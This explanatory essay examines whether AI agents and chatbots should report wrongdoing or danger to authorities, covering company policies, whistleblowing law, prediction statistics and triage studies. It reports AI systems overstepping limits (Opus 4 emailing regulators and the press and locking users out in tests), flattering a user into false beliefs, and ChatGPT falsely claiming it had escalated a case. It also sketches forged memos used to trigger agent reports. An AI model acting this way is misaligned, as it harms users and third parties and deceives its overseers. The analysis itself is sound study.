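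Claude may still object in the conversation, propose another way of doing the task, ask for authorisation, or decline to take part. The ban covers unauthorised reports, so Claude may also report a concern through a channel that someone with the proper authority has told it to use. For example, a hospital could tell Claude to send suspected prescription fraud to its compliance office.

OpenAI reaches much the same result for a different reason. Its 2025 Model Spec lets the assistant pursue only goals that come from the Spec or from legitimate instructions. OpenAI's examples of forbidden goals include enforcing law or morality through whistleblowing or vigilantism. An agent that finds a fraud while reconciling invoices can refuse to help hide it, but its job doesn't include punishing the fraudster.

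Anthropic's reasons are mostly about present conditions, so they would carry less weight if models improved and there were a proper system for receiving reports from them. OpenAI's rule would still apply even to an assistant with perfect judgement, because it concerns whose goals an assistant should serve.

Neither rule guarantees what a model will do, as the Philadelphia tip shows. But the tip is weak evidence against the constitution in particular, because Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, about three months before it published the constitution.

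### What the law asks of human whistleblowers

People who report their employers have to meet tests too, and the tests usually get stricter the further the information travels.

| Test | What the person needs | What changes outside the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| US federal employees | A reasonable belief that the information shows lawbreaking, gross waste, a specific danger to the public or similar wrongdoing | Little, unless the information is secret by law |
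| British workers | A reasonable belief that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show wrongdoing | For a regulator, they must also reasonably believe the allegation is substantially true; for the press, the tests are much stricter |
| EU whistleblower directive | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true | They may go straight to a regulator, but to the public only in limited cases, such as an imminent danger |
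| Richard De George's ethical test | A serious and considerable harm to the public | They should first tell a superior and then exhaust the internal channels |

The American philosopher De George thought that someone who met his conditions was permitted to go public. He thought they were obliged to only if they also had documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that going public would work.

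None of these tests requires certainty. American courts ask whether a disinterested observer who knew what the employee knew, and what the employee could easily have found out, could reasonably reach the same conclusion. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends that new laws for people who work in AI use reasonable belief as the standard. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the industry, also wants those laws to cover more than the catastrophic risks that California's SB 53 focuses on.

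A human analyst who found the same memos as Opus 4 could probably have met the standard for telling the FDA. Copying in ProPublica at the same time would have been harder to justify, because the regulators had had no chance to act. The vending-machine agent would not have met the standard, since it could have found the explanation for the fee in its own records. In Pennsylvania, it is a crime to pretend to have information about an offence, so a person who wrote the Philadelphia tip knowing they had no such information might have faced charges.

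The phrase "could easily have found out" is particularly hard to apply to an agent. The analyst can ask a colleague whether the memo was a draft that the board rejected, wait until Monday, or notice that the author was joking. An agent usually has to decide within the session, using only its task's files. Its conclusion could be reasonable given what it has read and still be wrong for a reason that many people in the office know.

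The law also assumes a whistleblower is a person. The EU directive defines one as a natural person, and the Dodd-Frank Act refers to individuals. Software can't suffer retaliation the way an employee can, but the employee using it might. If an agent emails the FDA from an analyst's account, her employer may blame her, and she could struggle to claim protection for a disclosure she didn't choose to make.

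### The case for an exception

Suppose an agent that compiles reports for a water company finds that the company's managers have been replacing high lead readings with safe ones. Everyone who receives the agent's work is in on the fraud, and children are drinking the water. If the agent refuses to write the next report, a manager can write it that afternoon. It seems perverse to require the agent, the only witness outside the conspiracy, to keep quiet because it is software.

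The case for letting agents report may get stronger as companies hand them more work. A large fraud used to need clerks, engineers and accountants, any of whom might have gone to a regulator. If agents take over those jobs and never report anything, a dishonest manager needs fewer human accomplices, and fewer people could discover the fraud.

*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues for whistleblowing by AI agents that companies use internally. These agents can read file systems and staff messages, and some are used to monitor the logs of human users and other AI systems, so they are likely to come across evidence of misconduct. It also argues that the closest alternatives have shortcomings. In its example, an agent traces a suspicious change to its own user, who has turned off alerts about unauthorised access and added an unexplained route for sending data out of the company. The agent reports the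 evidence through the company's internal whistleblowing channel without telling the user.

That example is persuasive partly because the report stays inside the company. The user has no right to be warned that security staff are about to look at what he did, and the staff can check whether he had permission before anyone calls the police. The example is much weaker support for the claim that the agent should have written to the FBI.

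Another argument is that silence would make the agent complicit. The philosopher Michael Davis explained the duty to blow the whistle this way in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996). On his account, people must speak up when they justifiably believe that their own work will contribute to a serious wrong if they don't. This fits the water company well, because the managers use the agent's reports to deceive the public. But the agent can stop contributing by refusing to write those reports. Complicity is therefore a better argument for refusing than for alerting the authorities, which has to be justified by the need to protect the children who are still drinking the water.

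A narrow exception might require a threat to many lives, strong documentary evidence, no honest person inside the organisation to tell, and too little time for anything else. But the agent would have to decide whether its case met these conditions. The agent in the vending simulation wrote of a critical failure less than 24 hours away after getting no answer through any other channel. It would have thought that its case met at least two of the conditions.

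### The case against

An agent that reports what it reads is also easy to exploit. Someone who wants to ruin a food wholesaler could email its accounts department a forged memo about selling spoiled meat. If the agent that sorts the inbox reports this to the food regulator, the complaint will seem to come from inside the firm. A person might fall for the memo too, but would probably mention it to somebody before reporting it. An attacker can also test versions of a forgery on his own copy of the model until one reliably triggers a report.

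Genuine files can mislead too, as with the clinic whose letter about the repaid money was in another folder. In the drug-trial test, the testers wrote every document, so the fraud was real within the story. In a real company, the same memo might be a training exercise or a lawyer's account of what a rival had done, and the regulator might see only the documents the agent chose.

An AI agent's mistakes would also repeat across copies of the model. If ten thousand accountants saw the same unfamiliar but legal tax arrangement, a few might suspect fraud, but ten thousand copies of one model would mostly reach the same conclusion. A single misreading could produce thousands of near-identical false reports in a week, each about a different innocent firm, and overwhelm the agency that had to read them. Askell and colleagues cite this correlation as one reason Claude should be more cautious than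 a person in the same position.

When an AI agent reports on its own, it is unclear who answers for a mistake, and investigators have nobody to question. The agent that offered to testify about the drug trial could not have done so, and its session would have ended by the time an investigator replied. A new session with the same model could read the email but might have no memory of writing it or access to the files it was based on.

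A firm that expected its agents to contact regulators would keep them away from sensitive files, including ones in which an agent might have helped honest staff find a fraud. Dishonest managers would be the most careful to do this, so after a few years, agents with permission to report might see mainly the files of companies that had done nothing wrong.

For now, these objections outweigh the case for an exception. Published tests show that a prompt's wording can change an agent's decision and that some models have reported harmless conduct. Nobody has published evidence that agents can reliably tell serious wrongdoing from harmless conduct. But most of the objections apply to reports that go straight from a model to an outside authority, and they are weaker if a person reads the report first.

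### Refusal and internal escalation

Refusing is the simplest alternative. The agent stops, says which part of the task it won't do, and explains why. This requires much less certainty than reporting, because a mistaken refusal usually delays the business, while a mistaken report could start an investigation. Refusing also lets the user correct the agent's suspicion if the task was legitimate, by explaining it and showing the missing letter. The idea is older than today's agents, and *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) cites a 2015 paper by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz on how a robot might appropriately reject an order.

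Refusing a task is different from obstructing the user. In some of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4 locked users out of systems it had access to. At a hospital or a power company, a lockout could do more damage than the suspected offence. An agent that declines to alter the lead readings should leave the files as it found them and not pretend to have changed them.

The agent can also tell an honest user what it found and urge her to report it, instead of reporting it on its own. If the analyst who asked Opus 4 a question had known nothing about the plan, it could have shown her the memo and told her she might want a lawyer before going to the FDA. She would have legal protection that the agent lacks, and she might know whether the board ever approved the plan. This doesn't work if the user is the suspect, and telling him might prompt him to delete the evidence.

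In those cases a company needs an internal channel that bypasses the user. It could go to the compliance office, the audit committee or an outside law firm, as long as the person under suspicion doesn't control it. Before the agent starts work, the company should tell it about the channel and what to send there. A compliance officer would know what the agent was for and which files it could see, unlike the recipients of Opus 4's email, who had never heard of the agent.

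Radical Compliance raises the question of what a compliance officer would do with a report from an AI agent, and whether the officer should ask the agent for more evidence. The officer could start with the documents, because an agent's summary may leave out facts that don't fit its conclusion. A useful report would quote the relevant passages, cite their sources, and list the innocent explanations the agent couldn't rule out. The officer should then confirm the facts with somebody who wasn't involved. If the officer decides to tell a regulator, the company makes the report under the name of a person who can answer questions.

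Companies should also measure how often reports sent through the channel are false alarms. If an agent sends forty reports in a month and thirty-nine have innocent explanations, staff will stop reading them carefully and may miss the one that doesn't. Companies can test the agent by planting one clear fraud and a few harmless oddities among its files and seeing which it reports.

Internal escalation is weakest when an organisation's leaders are all involved in the wrongdoing, which is also when it matters most. In a five-person firm, the owner who is stealing may also be the compliance officer. People could authorise an external reporting channel in advance for such cases. For example, a regulator could require water companies to connect any agent that handles safety readings to an inspector's office, where a human inspector would review the agent's reports before taking any other action.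 The managers would know about the connection from the start, and the agent would be following a rule that people had made.

Machines already report emergencies under rules like that. Since 2018 the European Union has required new car models to include eCall, which automatically dials 112 after a serious crash and sends the car's location. Few people find this sinister, because the system responds to a definite event, such as an airbag going off, and then connects the operator to whoever is in the car. Fraud has no such definite signal, so somebody would have to read the agent's evidence and try to work out what the agent had missed.

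## How well danger can be recognised from a conversation

A conversation gives no signal as definite as an airbag going off, because a man planning a murder, a man who has lost his temper and a man writing a screenplay can all type the same sentence. The case for each of the four positions depends heavily on how often an AI system or a reviewer can tell these men apart. A duty to warn will do a lot of damage if companies mostly report harmless people. If companies can reliably identify the dangerous ones, confidentiality is much harder to defend.

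### Why most alarms about a rare danger are false

If a danger is rare enough, even a very accurate filter will be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. The share of its alarms that turn out to be real is its positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, or how common the danger is among everyone the filter watches. The sensitivity, s, is the share of dangerous people the filter flags, and f is the share of harmless people it flags. The formula divides the true alarms by all the alarms.

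Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and one in ten million of them, or 120 people, is planning an attack. A filter catches 99 per cent of these people and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Staff then read the flagged conversations, keeping 90 per cent of the true alarms and 0.1 per cent of the false ones. These rates are illustrative and generous to the company.

| | People planning an attack | Everyone else | Share planning an attack |
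|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 120 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| After the filter | 119 | 1.2 million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| After human review | 107 | 1,200 | About 8 per cent |
| After review, if staff keep 1 per cent of false alarms | 107 | 12,000 | Under 1 per cent |

With the original rates, checking the users once would lead the company to report about 1,300 people, roughly eleven out of twelve of them harmless. If the filter ran every week and different people set it off each time, the company would report more than 60,000 harmless people a year. It could report far fewer people by requiring stronger evidence, as OpenAI may be doing with its about 200 referrals a quarter, but it would then miss more of the attackers.

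The figure of 8 per cent holds only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the filter's. They probably aren't, because a joke about bombing an office can look like a real threat to a reviewer for the same reason the filter flagged it. The last row of the table shows the result if reviewers wrongly keep one false alarm in a hundred. If the reviewers made exactly the same mistakes as the filter, all 1.2 million false alarms would pass the review.

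Correlation barely helps catch attackers. If reviewers can recognise 108 of the 120 attackers, at best the filter will have flagged all 108, and the reviewers will catch one more than in the example. A review is most useful when it brings in evidence the filter didn't have, such as the Florida man's text messages to his former girlfriend.

The base rate matters just as much. If one user in a million were planning an attack, the same filter and reviewers would produce about 1,070 true reports and 1,200 false ones, so nearly half the reports would be true. A company looking for all serious violence, including violence against partners, would therefore get a larger share of true reports than one looking only for massacres, if its filter worked equally well on both.

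### How well clinicians and risk scores predict harm

No tool for predicting violence is nearly as accurate as the filter in the example. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of 36 tools that hospitals use on patients leaving secure psychiatric care. For the four tools with enough good data to combine, a randomly chosen patient who was later violent had scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who wasn't 64 to 72 per cent of the time, depending on the tool. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

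In the nine studies that also reported classification accuracy, the tools correctly identified between 33 and 80 per cent of the patients who went on to be violent and between 55 and 85 per cent of those who did not. Even a tool with the best figure in both ranges would wrongly flag 180 million of the chatbot's 1.2 billion users. Real performance may be worse, since Ogonah and colleagues judged 49 of the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias.

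The positive predictive values in these studies seem respectable, at 30 to 74 per cent, but the patients had already come to a secure hospital, most of them after a violent or criminal incident. About 4 per cent of such patients commit another violent offence each year. *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations* summarises an earlier meta-analysis by Fazel and colleagues, which found a median positive predictive value of about 41 per cent. So more than half of the people a typical tool rated high-risk were not violent, even in groups where violence was fairly common. The American Psychiatric Association had told the *Tarasoff* court much the same about therapists' predictions.

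Suicide is harder still to predict. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later killed themselves. Only 41 per cent of those who died had expressed such thoughts when assessed. Among people who had expressed them, 1.7 per cent died by suicide over an average of nine years, and outside psychiatric settings the figure was 0.3 per cent. Results varied widely between studies. A stated plan was a stronger sign than a thought alone, though only four studies looked at plans.

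Machine learning hasn't solved this problem. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records. In the pooled results, the algorithms gave a high-risk label to people who later harmed or killed themselves between 6.5 and 9.9 times as often as to people who didn't. For the filter in the worked example, the same ratio is 990.

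Spittal and colleagues then calculated what share of alarms would be correct in different groups if an algorithm had a ratio of 10. In the general population, 0.1 per cent of its alarms about future suicide would be correct. Among people who had just left hospital after harming themselves, 17 per cent of its alarms about suicide and 66 per cent of its alarms about further self-harm would be correct. The algorithm is equally accurate in all three cases, and the percentages differ only because the base rates do.

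Relying on risk ratings also leaves many people without help. According to *Risk Assessment Tools and Data-Driven Approaches for Predicting and Preventing Suicidal Behavior*, most suicides occur among patients rated low-risk, because that group is much larger.

Defenders of clinical judgement can reply that much of this research tests a single warning sign or a fixed score. *Suicide risk assessment* points out that therapists would never rely on one or two factors when assessing a patient, but would form an impression of the whole person. This is a fair objection to the studies, but it doesn't help a content reviewer much, since they have never met the user.

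Predicting who will die within several years is also a different task from recognising an emergency tonight. A user who writes that she has swallowed the pills is reporting an emergency, so the AI doesn't need to predict one. Offering help to someone who mentions suicide is worthwhile even if they would never have acted on it, because suicidal thoughts are miserable in themselves. Spittal and colleagues recommend that hospitals stop sorting self-harm patients by predicted risk and instead assess what each of them needs. A chatbot can similarly offer support to everyone who mentions suicide, but sending police to all of them would do great harm.

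### Making a threat and posing one

A company that reads conversations has the user's own account of what they want to do, which a hospital's risk score lacks. Threat assessment, a method that grew out of the US Secret Service's work on attacks against public figures, uses this kind of evidence. Assessors look at what a person does and says rather than whether they fit a profile.

People who assess threats distinguish between making a threat and posing one. A football fan who screams that he'll kill the referee probably poses no threat. A man who buys a gun and finds out when his former wife leaves for work does pose one, even if he never mentions it. The man in Namyangju threatened Anthropic's headquarters, but the police found no explosives to suggest that he posed a threat. The Florida man's alleged plan to wait for his former girlfriend at her gym is much closer to posing one. OpenAI's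 looser criteria make it easier to refer someone who seems to pose a threat but hasn't made one.

Many attackers tell a third party that they intend to harm a target, which researchers call leakage. Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, studied 170 people who carried out mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Of these, 79 had leaked their intentions, most of them in person and only ten online. Just 35 of the 79 had specifically threatened a shooting, while the others had talked about violence more generally. Leakage was most common among young attackers, with 18 of the 21 who were 20 or younger having leaked their intentions.

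If the 120 attackers in the worked example behaved like these, only about 56 would tell anyone, and a company could not catch the rest from their words however good its filter was. With the same false alarms as before, about 4 per cent of its reports would then concern real attackers. Some attackers would also tell someone too late for anyone to stop them. The man who attacked the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh revealed his intention about a minute before he went in, according to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*. But all the shootings that Peterson and colleagues studied came before ChatGPT, and people may tell a chatbot things they would hide from a friend.

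A chatbot may also pick up subtler signs. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* describes "leaking" as a broader idea that includes preparations for an offence and a preoccupation with earlier offences. Questions about weapons or past killings can reveal such interests, but history students and fans of true-crime podcasts ask them too.

Figures on leakage measure how many attackers talked beforehand, but a reviewer needs to know how many of the people who talk like this go on to attack. Peterson and colleagues had no comparison group of people who said similar things and then did nothing. There are probably very many such people. *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* notes that many people show the same warning signs and only a tiny fraction of them carry out a mass shooting.

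Peterson and colleagues interpret leakage as mostly a cry for help. Shooters who had received counselling had seven times the odds of leaking, and those who had been suicidal beforehand were also more likely to leak. Uneven records could explain part of this pattern, because investigators may learn more about both the counselling and the threats of a well-documented shooter. Still, the pattern is a good reason to ask whether someone who threatens others is also suicidal. Peterson and colleagues warn that criminal charges could make such a person's crisis worse.

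### Models judging doorbell videos and emergency calls

Early tests of whether AI models could judge when to call the police went badly. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet on frames from 928 Amazon Ring doorbell videos. The researchers asked each model whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether somebody should call the police.

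Human annotators saw a theft or break-in in 39 per cent of the videos. None of Gemini's answers stated that a crime was happening, yet about 45 per cent of them recommended calling the police. For videos in which the annotators saw no crime, GPT-4 recommended calling the police in 12 per cent of its answers (excluding its many refusals), Gemini in 39 per cent and Claude in 43 per cent. In neighbourhoods where most residents were not white, Claude recommended calling the police in 45 per cent of cases, whether or not the video showed a crime.

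The neighbourhood also seemed to affect the answers, although the models were never told where a video came from. After the researchers controlled for the activity in the video, the time of day and other factors, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend the police in areas with more white residents. In the raw figures, however, when a video showed a crime, Gemini recommended the police more often in mostly white areas, in 65 per cent of cases compared with 52 per cent elsewhere. Darker skin did not make any of the models more likely to recommend the police.

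The test was harsh, because the models saw silent still frames and had to answer yes or no, whereas a neighbour could have asked the householder whether she was expecting a parcel. Jain and colleagues didn't measure how often people would call the police over the same videos. The three models are long out of date, but a 2026 survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, still uses GPT-4's advice to call the police about a man standing at a door as an example of inconsistent judgement.

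The closest later test, Guey, Zhang and colleagues' *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), used newer models and a different task. It gave 11 models transcripts of invented 911 calls and asked them to choose one of five urgency levels. Each call came in two versions that differed only in a detail about somebody's religion, sex or race.

When the caller described violence in progress, a detail about the person's identity made almost no difference: the urgency ratings for the two versions of the call differed by an average of 0.015 of a level. When the danger was unclear, the average gap was 0.207, and every shift of half a level or more came from these calls. A man who abandoned a bag at an underground station got a more urgent response if the caller mentioned signs that he was Muslim. But the same kind of detail made some models treat a man loitering near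 a monument as less urgent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its rating by more than one and a half levels on average. In English, describing a man who had followed someone home as Black also reduced the urgency.

A simple bias against a race or against Muslims doesn't explain shifts in both directions. But Guey and colleagues did show that models rely on irrelevant details when the relevant ones are missing. Most worrying conversations with a chatbot are closer to the case of the loitering man than to a stabbing in progress. The test also assumed that somebody had already decided to call 911, so it provides little evidence of how often models would recommend a needless call.

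### Missed emergencies and needless alarms

Tests of medical and psychiatric triage (deciding how soon someone needs care) give a better idea of when models urge too much or too little. The broadest is *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, by Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026). They wrote 112 cases with AI's help, had clinicians check them, and asked each chatbot to choose between routine care, an assessment within a week, an assessment within 48 hours, and immediate help.

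The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5 per cent, and in all 23 they recommended help within 48 hours. They often recognised that the person was getting much worse, but judged the case less urgent because a familiar sign, such as an active wish to die, was absent. They expressed high confidence in all 23 answers, so a reviewer could not have found the mistakes by looking for answers that expressed doubt.

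The chatbots overstated the urgency far more often, in 763 of their 786 wrong answers. They recommended faster care than necessary in 54 per cent of routine cases and in 80 per cent of cases that could have waited up to a week. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of more of the other cases. Clinicians also found the middle of the scale difficult. Two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63 per cent of the time on average, so some of the chatbots' mistakes may be matters of opinion.

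*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more alarming result for OpenAI's health tool, which underrated 52 per cent of emergencies. That figure comes from only two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and the asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. The tool missed none of the textbook emergencies, such as strokes, in a supplementary test. It recommended more care than necessary in 65 per cent of the non-urgent cases, but sent none of those patients to an emergency department.

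The same tool's suicide banner appeared inconsistently. For a man who said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared in all 16 tests when he gave only his symptoms, but in none when the researchers added normal blood results. Blood tests can't show whether someone will take an overdose. Across a wider set of cases, the banner appeared more reliably for a patient who hadn't thought of a method than for patients who had.

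More recent models still miss emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underrated 8 per cent of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16 per cent and Grok 4.1 22 per cent, while between 5 and 7 per cent of all their answers were too urgent. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, which tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao, 10 to 22 per cent of answers were not urgent enough and 8 to 11 per cent were too urgent. The best of the three gave a complete response to a crisis only 40 per cent of the time. The studies used different cases and scales, so models should not be ranked across them, but in each study chatbots sometimes treated cases as less urgent than they were.

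Some of these errors may be fairly easy to fix. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots mostly ranked cases correctly by urgency but set the thresholds between categories in the wrong places. When the researchers adjusted the thresholds for each chatbot, accuracy improved without more missed emergencies. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found a similar problem in tasks such as loan approval and content moderation, where models differed widely in when they handed a decision to a person. A company that replaces one model with another may therefore unintentionally change how readily its chatbot urges users to call for help.

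### What a conversation leaves out

In nearly all these tests, the researchers supplied the facts. The messages in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study were about 560 words long and contained everything a clinician would need to choose the right category. A frightened person may type only nine words, and a model that does well with the full story could do much worse with so little information.

Tone is the most obvious thing missing from a written conversation. "I'm going to kill him" may be about a husband who has forgotten to collect the children, and a friend who heard it would know at once that it wasn't a threat. A 911 dispatcher can hear whether the caller is whispering. A voice chatbot may detect this too, but a reviewer reading the transcript later can't.

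The AI also has little information about the person's history. Even months of chats may not reveal that the user has a conviction for stalking, or that he makes the same empty threat whenever he drinks. A chatbot usually can't contact the user's relatives. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that psychiatrists often depend on what relatives can tell them, particularly when patients don't realise that they are ill.

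The AI also cannot be sure who is typing. A fourteen-year-old may be using a parent's account, or a swatter may be posing as his victim. The AI hears only one side of any quarrel. A man who says that his wife is violent and has taken the children may be a victim, or she may have fled from him. If she has, helping him persuade the police to find her could put her in great danger.

A few questions could fill some of these gaps. The AI can ask whether the other person is there now, whether anyone is hurt, whether there is a weapon within reach, and whether the user is describing something real. Suppose the chance that a user is dangerous is 1 in 10,000, as after the filter in the worked example. If he gives two answers that are each ten times as common among dangerous users as among others, and the answers are independent of each other, the chance rises to about 1 in 100. *Between Help and Harm*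 (2025), a test of how models handle mental health crises, uses a scoring guide written by experts. Under that guide, the best replies in one type of crisis check for immediate risk and ask about a crisis plan. Weilnhammer and colleagues did not test whether chatbots ask good questions, so there is less evidence on this than on chatbots' first answers.

A chatbot's questions work best when the user wants help. A woman whose brother has taken too many pills has good reason to say truthfully whether she can wake him, but a man planning a murder can claim that he is researching a novel. If the company's reviewers may also read his answers, the chatbot is gathering evidence against him while it appears to be looking after him. Users should know before they answer that reviewers may read what they write, even though some will then say less.

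### Why urging can tolerate more mistakes

A low positive predictive value doesn't by itself show that a company should stay silent. If p is the chance that the danger is real, acting makes sense when

p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × harm done by acting needlessly

In the worked example, 8 per cent of reports are real, so there are about eleven needless reports for every real one. Reporting is worthwhile if a real report prevents, on average, more than eleven times the harm that a needless one causes. It would easily pass this test if a real report stopped a massacre and needless ones led to nothing worse than a polite conversation on the doorstep. It might not pass if most real reports arrived too late and some needless ones ended in armed raids or weeks in custody. Without the human review, there would be 10,000 needless reports for every real one, and hardly any reporting policy would be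 justified.

A needless suggestion to call someone does much less harm than a needless report, so urging users to call can be worthwhile even when the danger is unlikely and some will ignore the advice.

The user's own check is also worth more than a reviewer's second reading of the same words, because the user has different evidence from the AI and so will usually make different mistakes. This doesn't hold when the user and the AI already share a false belief, as can happen when the user has delusions.

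The AI shouldn't urge people to call for help at every hint of trouble. Weilnhammer and colleagues note that exaggerated advice may erode users' trust. Someone whom a chatbot has sent to urgent care three times for ordinary anxiety may ignore the same advice when she is having a heart attack.

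## Users sent to the authorities over false beliefs

If a chatbot has already persuaded a user that a danger is real, the user cannot act as a check on its advice to call the police. The press calls the worst cases "AI psychosis", in which someone develops delusions, or their existing delusions deepen, while they are using a chatbot heavily. The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* points out that this is not a clinical diagnosis. No one has established how often the chatbot causes the illness and how often people who are already becoming ill use it more.

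### How a chatbot can create an emergency

Most cases begin with ordinary use. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) describes a gradual drift in which the chatbot affirms and amplifies unusual beliefs that nobody else gets the chance to question. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so if it called a user's theory original on Monday, that praise may inform its reply on Wednesday. Developers also train models partly on which replies people prefer, and people tend to prefer agreement. Researchers call the resulting tendency to flatter and agree with users sycophancy.

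The chatbot then adds detail, such as a name for the theory, equations or test results. The user may take these as fresh evidence, although they come from the same source as the compliments. The user then reasons that an important discovery must have consequences, and that if those are dangerous, somebody ought to warn the authorities. In the simulated conversations of *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), the belief hardens at around the seventh to ninth exchange, when the user pulls away from other people and treats the chatbot as their only confidant.

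*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent of their messages, and they sometimes explained away evidence against those ideas. Two of the 19 users felt they needed to take their discoveries to authorities such as the media, security agencies or scientific institutions. These figures can't be generalized to ordinary users because the researchers chose people who had come to harm.

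### Allan Brooks's discovery

The best-documented case of a chatbot sending someone to the authorities over a false belief is that of Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Cobourg, Ontario, who told his story to the *New York Times* in August 2025. Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026) gives a detailed account. On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, Brooks asked ChatGPT about the number. He remarked that mathematics seemed a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Within days they had a theory in which numbers change over time, which ChatGPT named "chronoarithmics". Brooks had not graduated from high school and had no training in computing. He ran the code that ChatGPT guided him through without knowing what it did.

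ChatGPT then told him that the theory could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. On 13 May he asked whether it was stuck in some kind of role play. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in Brooks's lawsuit against OpenAI, reproduces ChatGPT's answer that he had "cracked 1024-bit keys" and wouldn't be debugging code if this were only a story. But ChatGPT was offering its own earlier output as proof, since the claim about the keys had come from ChatGPT, which had also set him to work on the code.

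ChatGPT also pressed Brooks to warn the authorities. On 15 May he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other bodies, attaching disclosure documents that ChatGPT had prepared. At its suggestion, he called himself an independent researcher on LinkedIn so that people would take him seriously. Transcripts obtained by CTV News and quoted by CP24 (2025) include the line "the implications are real and urgent".

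Only one person answered Brooks, a cryptography expert who sent him some puzzles to solve with his method and then stopped replying. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because the discovery was so serious, that he had a "moral obligation" to escalate, and that at least one national security agency was probably watching him. ChatGPT's explanation made the silence count as confirmation, although a reply would have counted as confirmation too. The silence was weak evidence against the discovery, because an email containing a working method for breaking encryption is somewhat more likely to get an answer than one without.

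Brooks began checking through his curtains for a black van and looking for agents among the parents at his son's school. When he told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was manic, it replied that he was neither manic nor delusional. When he wrote that he needed human help, it praised him. According to the complaint, he asked more than 50 times whether any of this was real.

Brooks gave up the belief after consulting another chatbot, Google's Gemini. He had asked it about the theory earlier, but in a leading way, and it had answered that if the theory worked he would be a modern Einstein. On 24 May he opened a new chat and described the discovery neutrally, as a hypothetical. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero. He spent half an hour pasting each chatbot's arguments into the other, and eventually ChatGPT replied that it had made the story up.

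Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that persists despite contrary evidence. Brooks doubted his belief throughout and gave it up soon after getting a clear answer, so "delusion" may be too strong a word for it. If so, ChatGPT could probably have ended the episode on any of the 50 occasions by answering him honestly.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the whole transcript of more than a million words. He applied OpenAI's own safety tools to one conversation of over 200 messages. By Milton's account, ChatGPT had agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86 per cent of its messages and flattered him as unique in 91 per cent. OpenAI therefore had software that could have detected the problem. But Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the company hadn't connected the software to anything that would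 act on the results.

### False claims of having reported

Once Brooks understood what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It said it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" and later that staff would review the case as a high-severity incident. When he asked for proof, it said that his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag and that it had triggered another manually. Futurism quotes Adler calling these statements "a bunch of false promises".

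ChatGPT could not do this. Yet Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added the ability since he left. It confirmed that it had not. An ordinary user is even less likely to realize that the claims are false, particularly now that OpenAI staff do read some flagged conversations.

Such claims can do as much harm as the false promises of rescue that some models made in emergency tests. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff himself. Nolan reports that they sent mostly generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings, though in one they eventually acknowledged a critical failure in the company's safeguards. ChatGPT would have helped him more by saying that it couldn't contact anyone and explaining how to complain.

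### What happened to other users

Most other published cases involve the authorities differently. Tom Millar, a former correctional officer from Sudbury, Ontario, became convinced with a chatbot's encouragement that he was a visionary physicist, and petitioned the Vatican to make him pope. Joe Alary of Toronto believed his chatbot was helping him develop a grand theory of physics. His therapist thought he sounded manic and called the police, and he ended up on a psychiatric ward. He then refused mood stabilisers after the chatbot supported his doubts about them.

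Alex Taylor, who was 35 and had schizoaffective disorder, came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. In April 2025 he told ChatGPT that he would "spill blood" and get the police to shoot him. ChatGPT seemed to encourage him at first and only later urged him to seek help. After a fight with him, his father called the police, hoping for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot and killed him.

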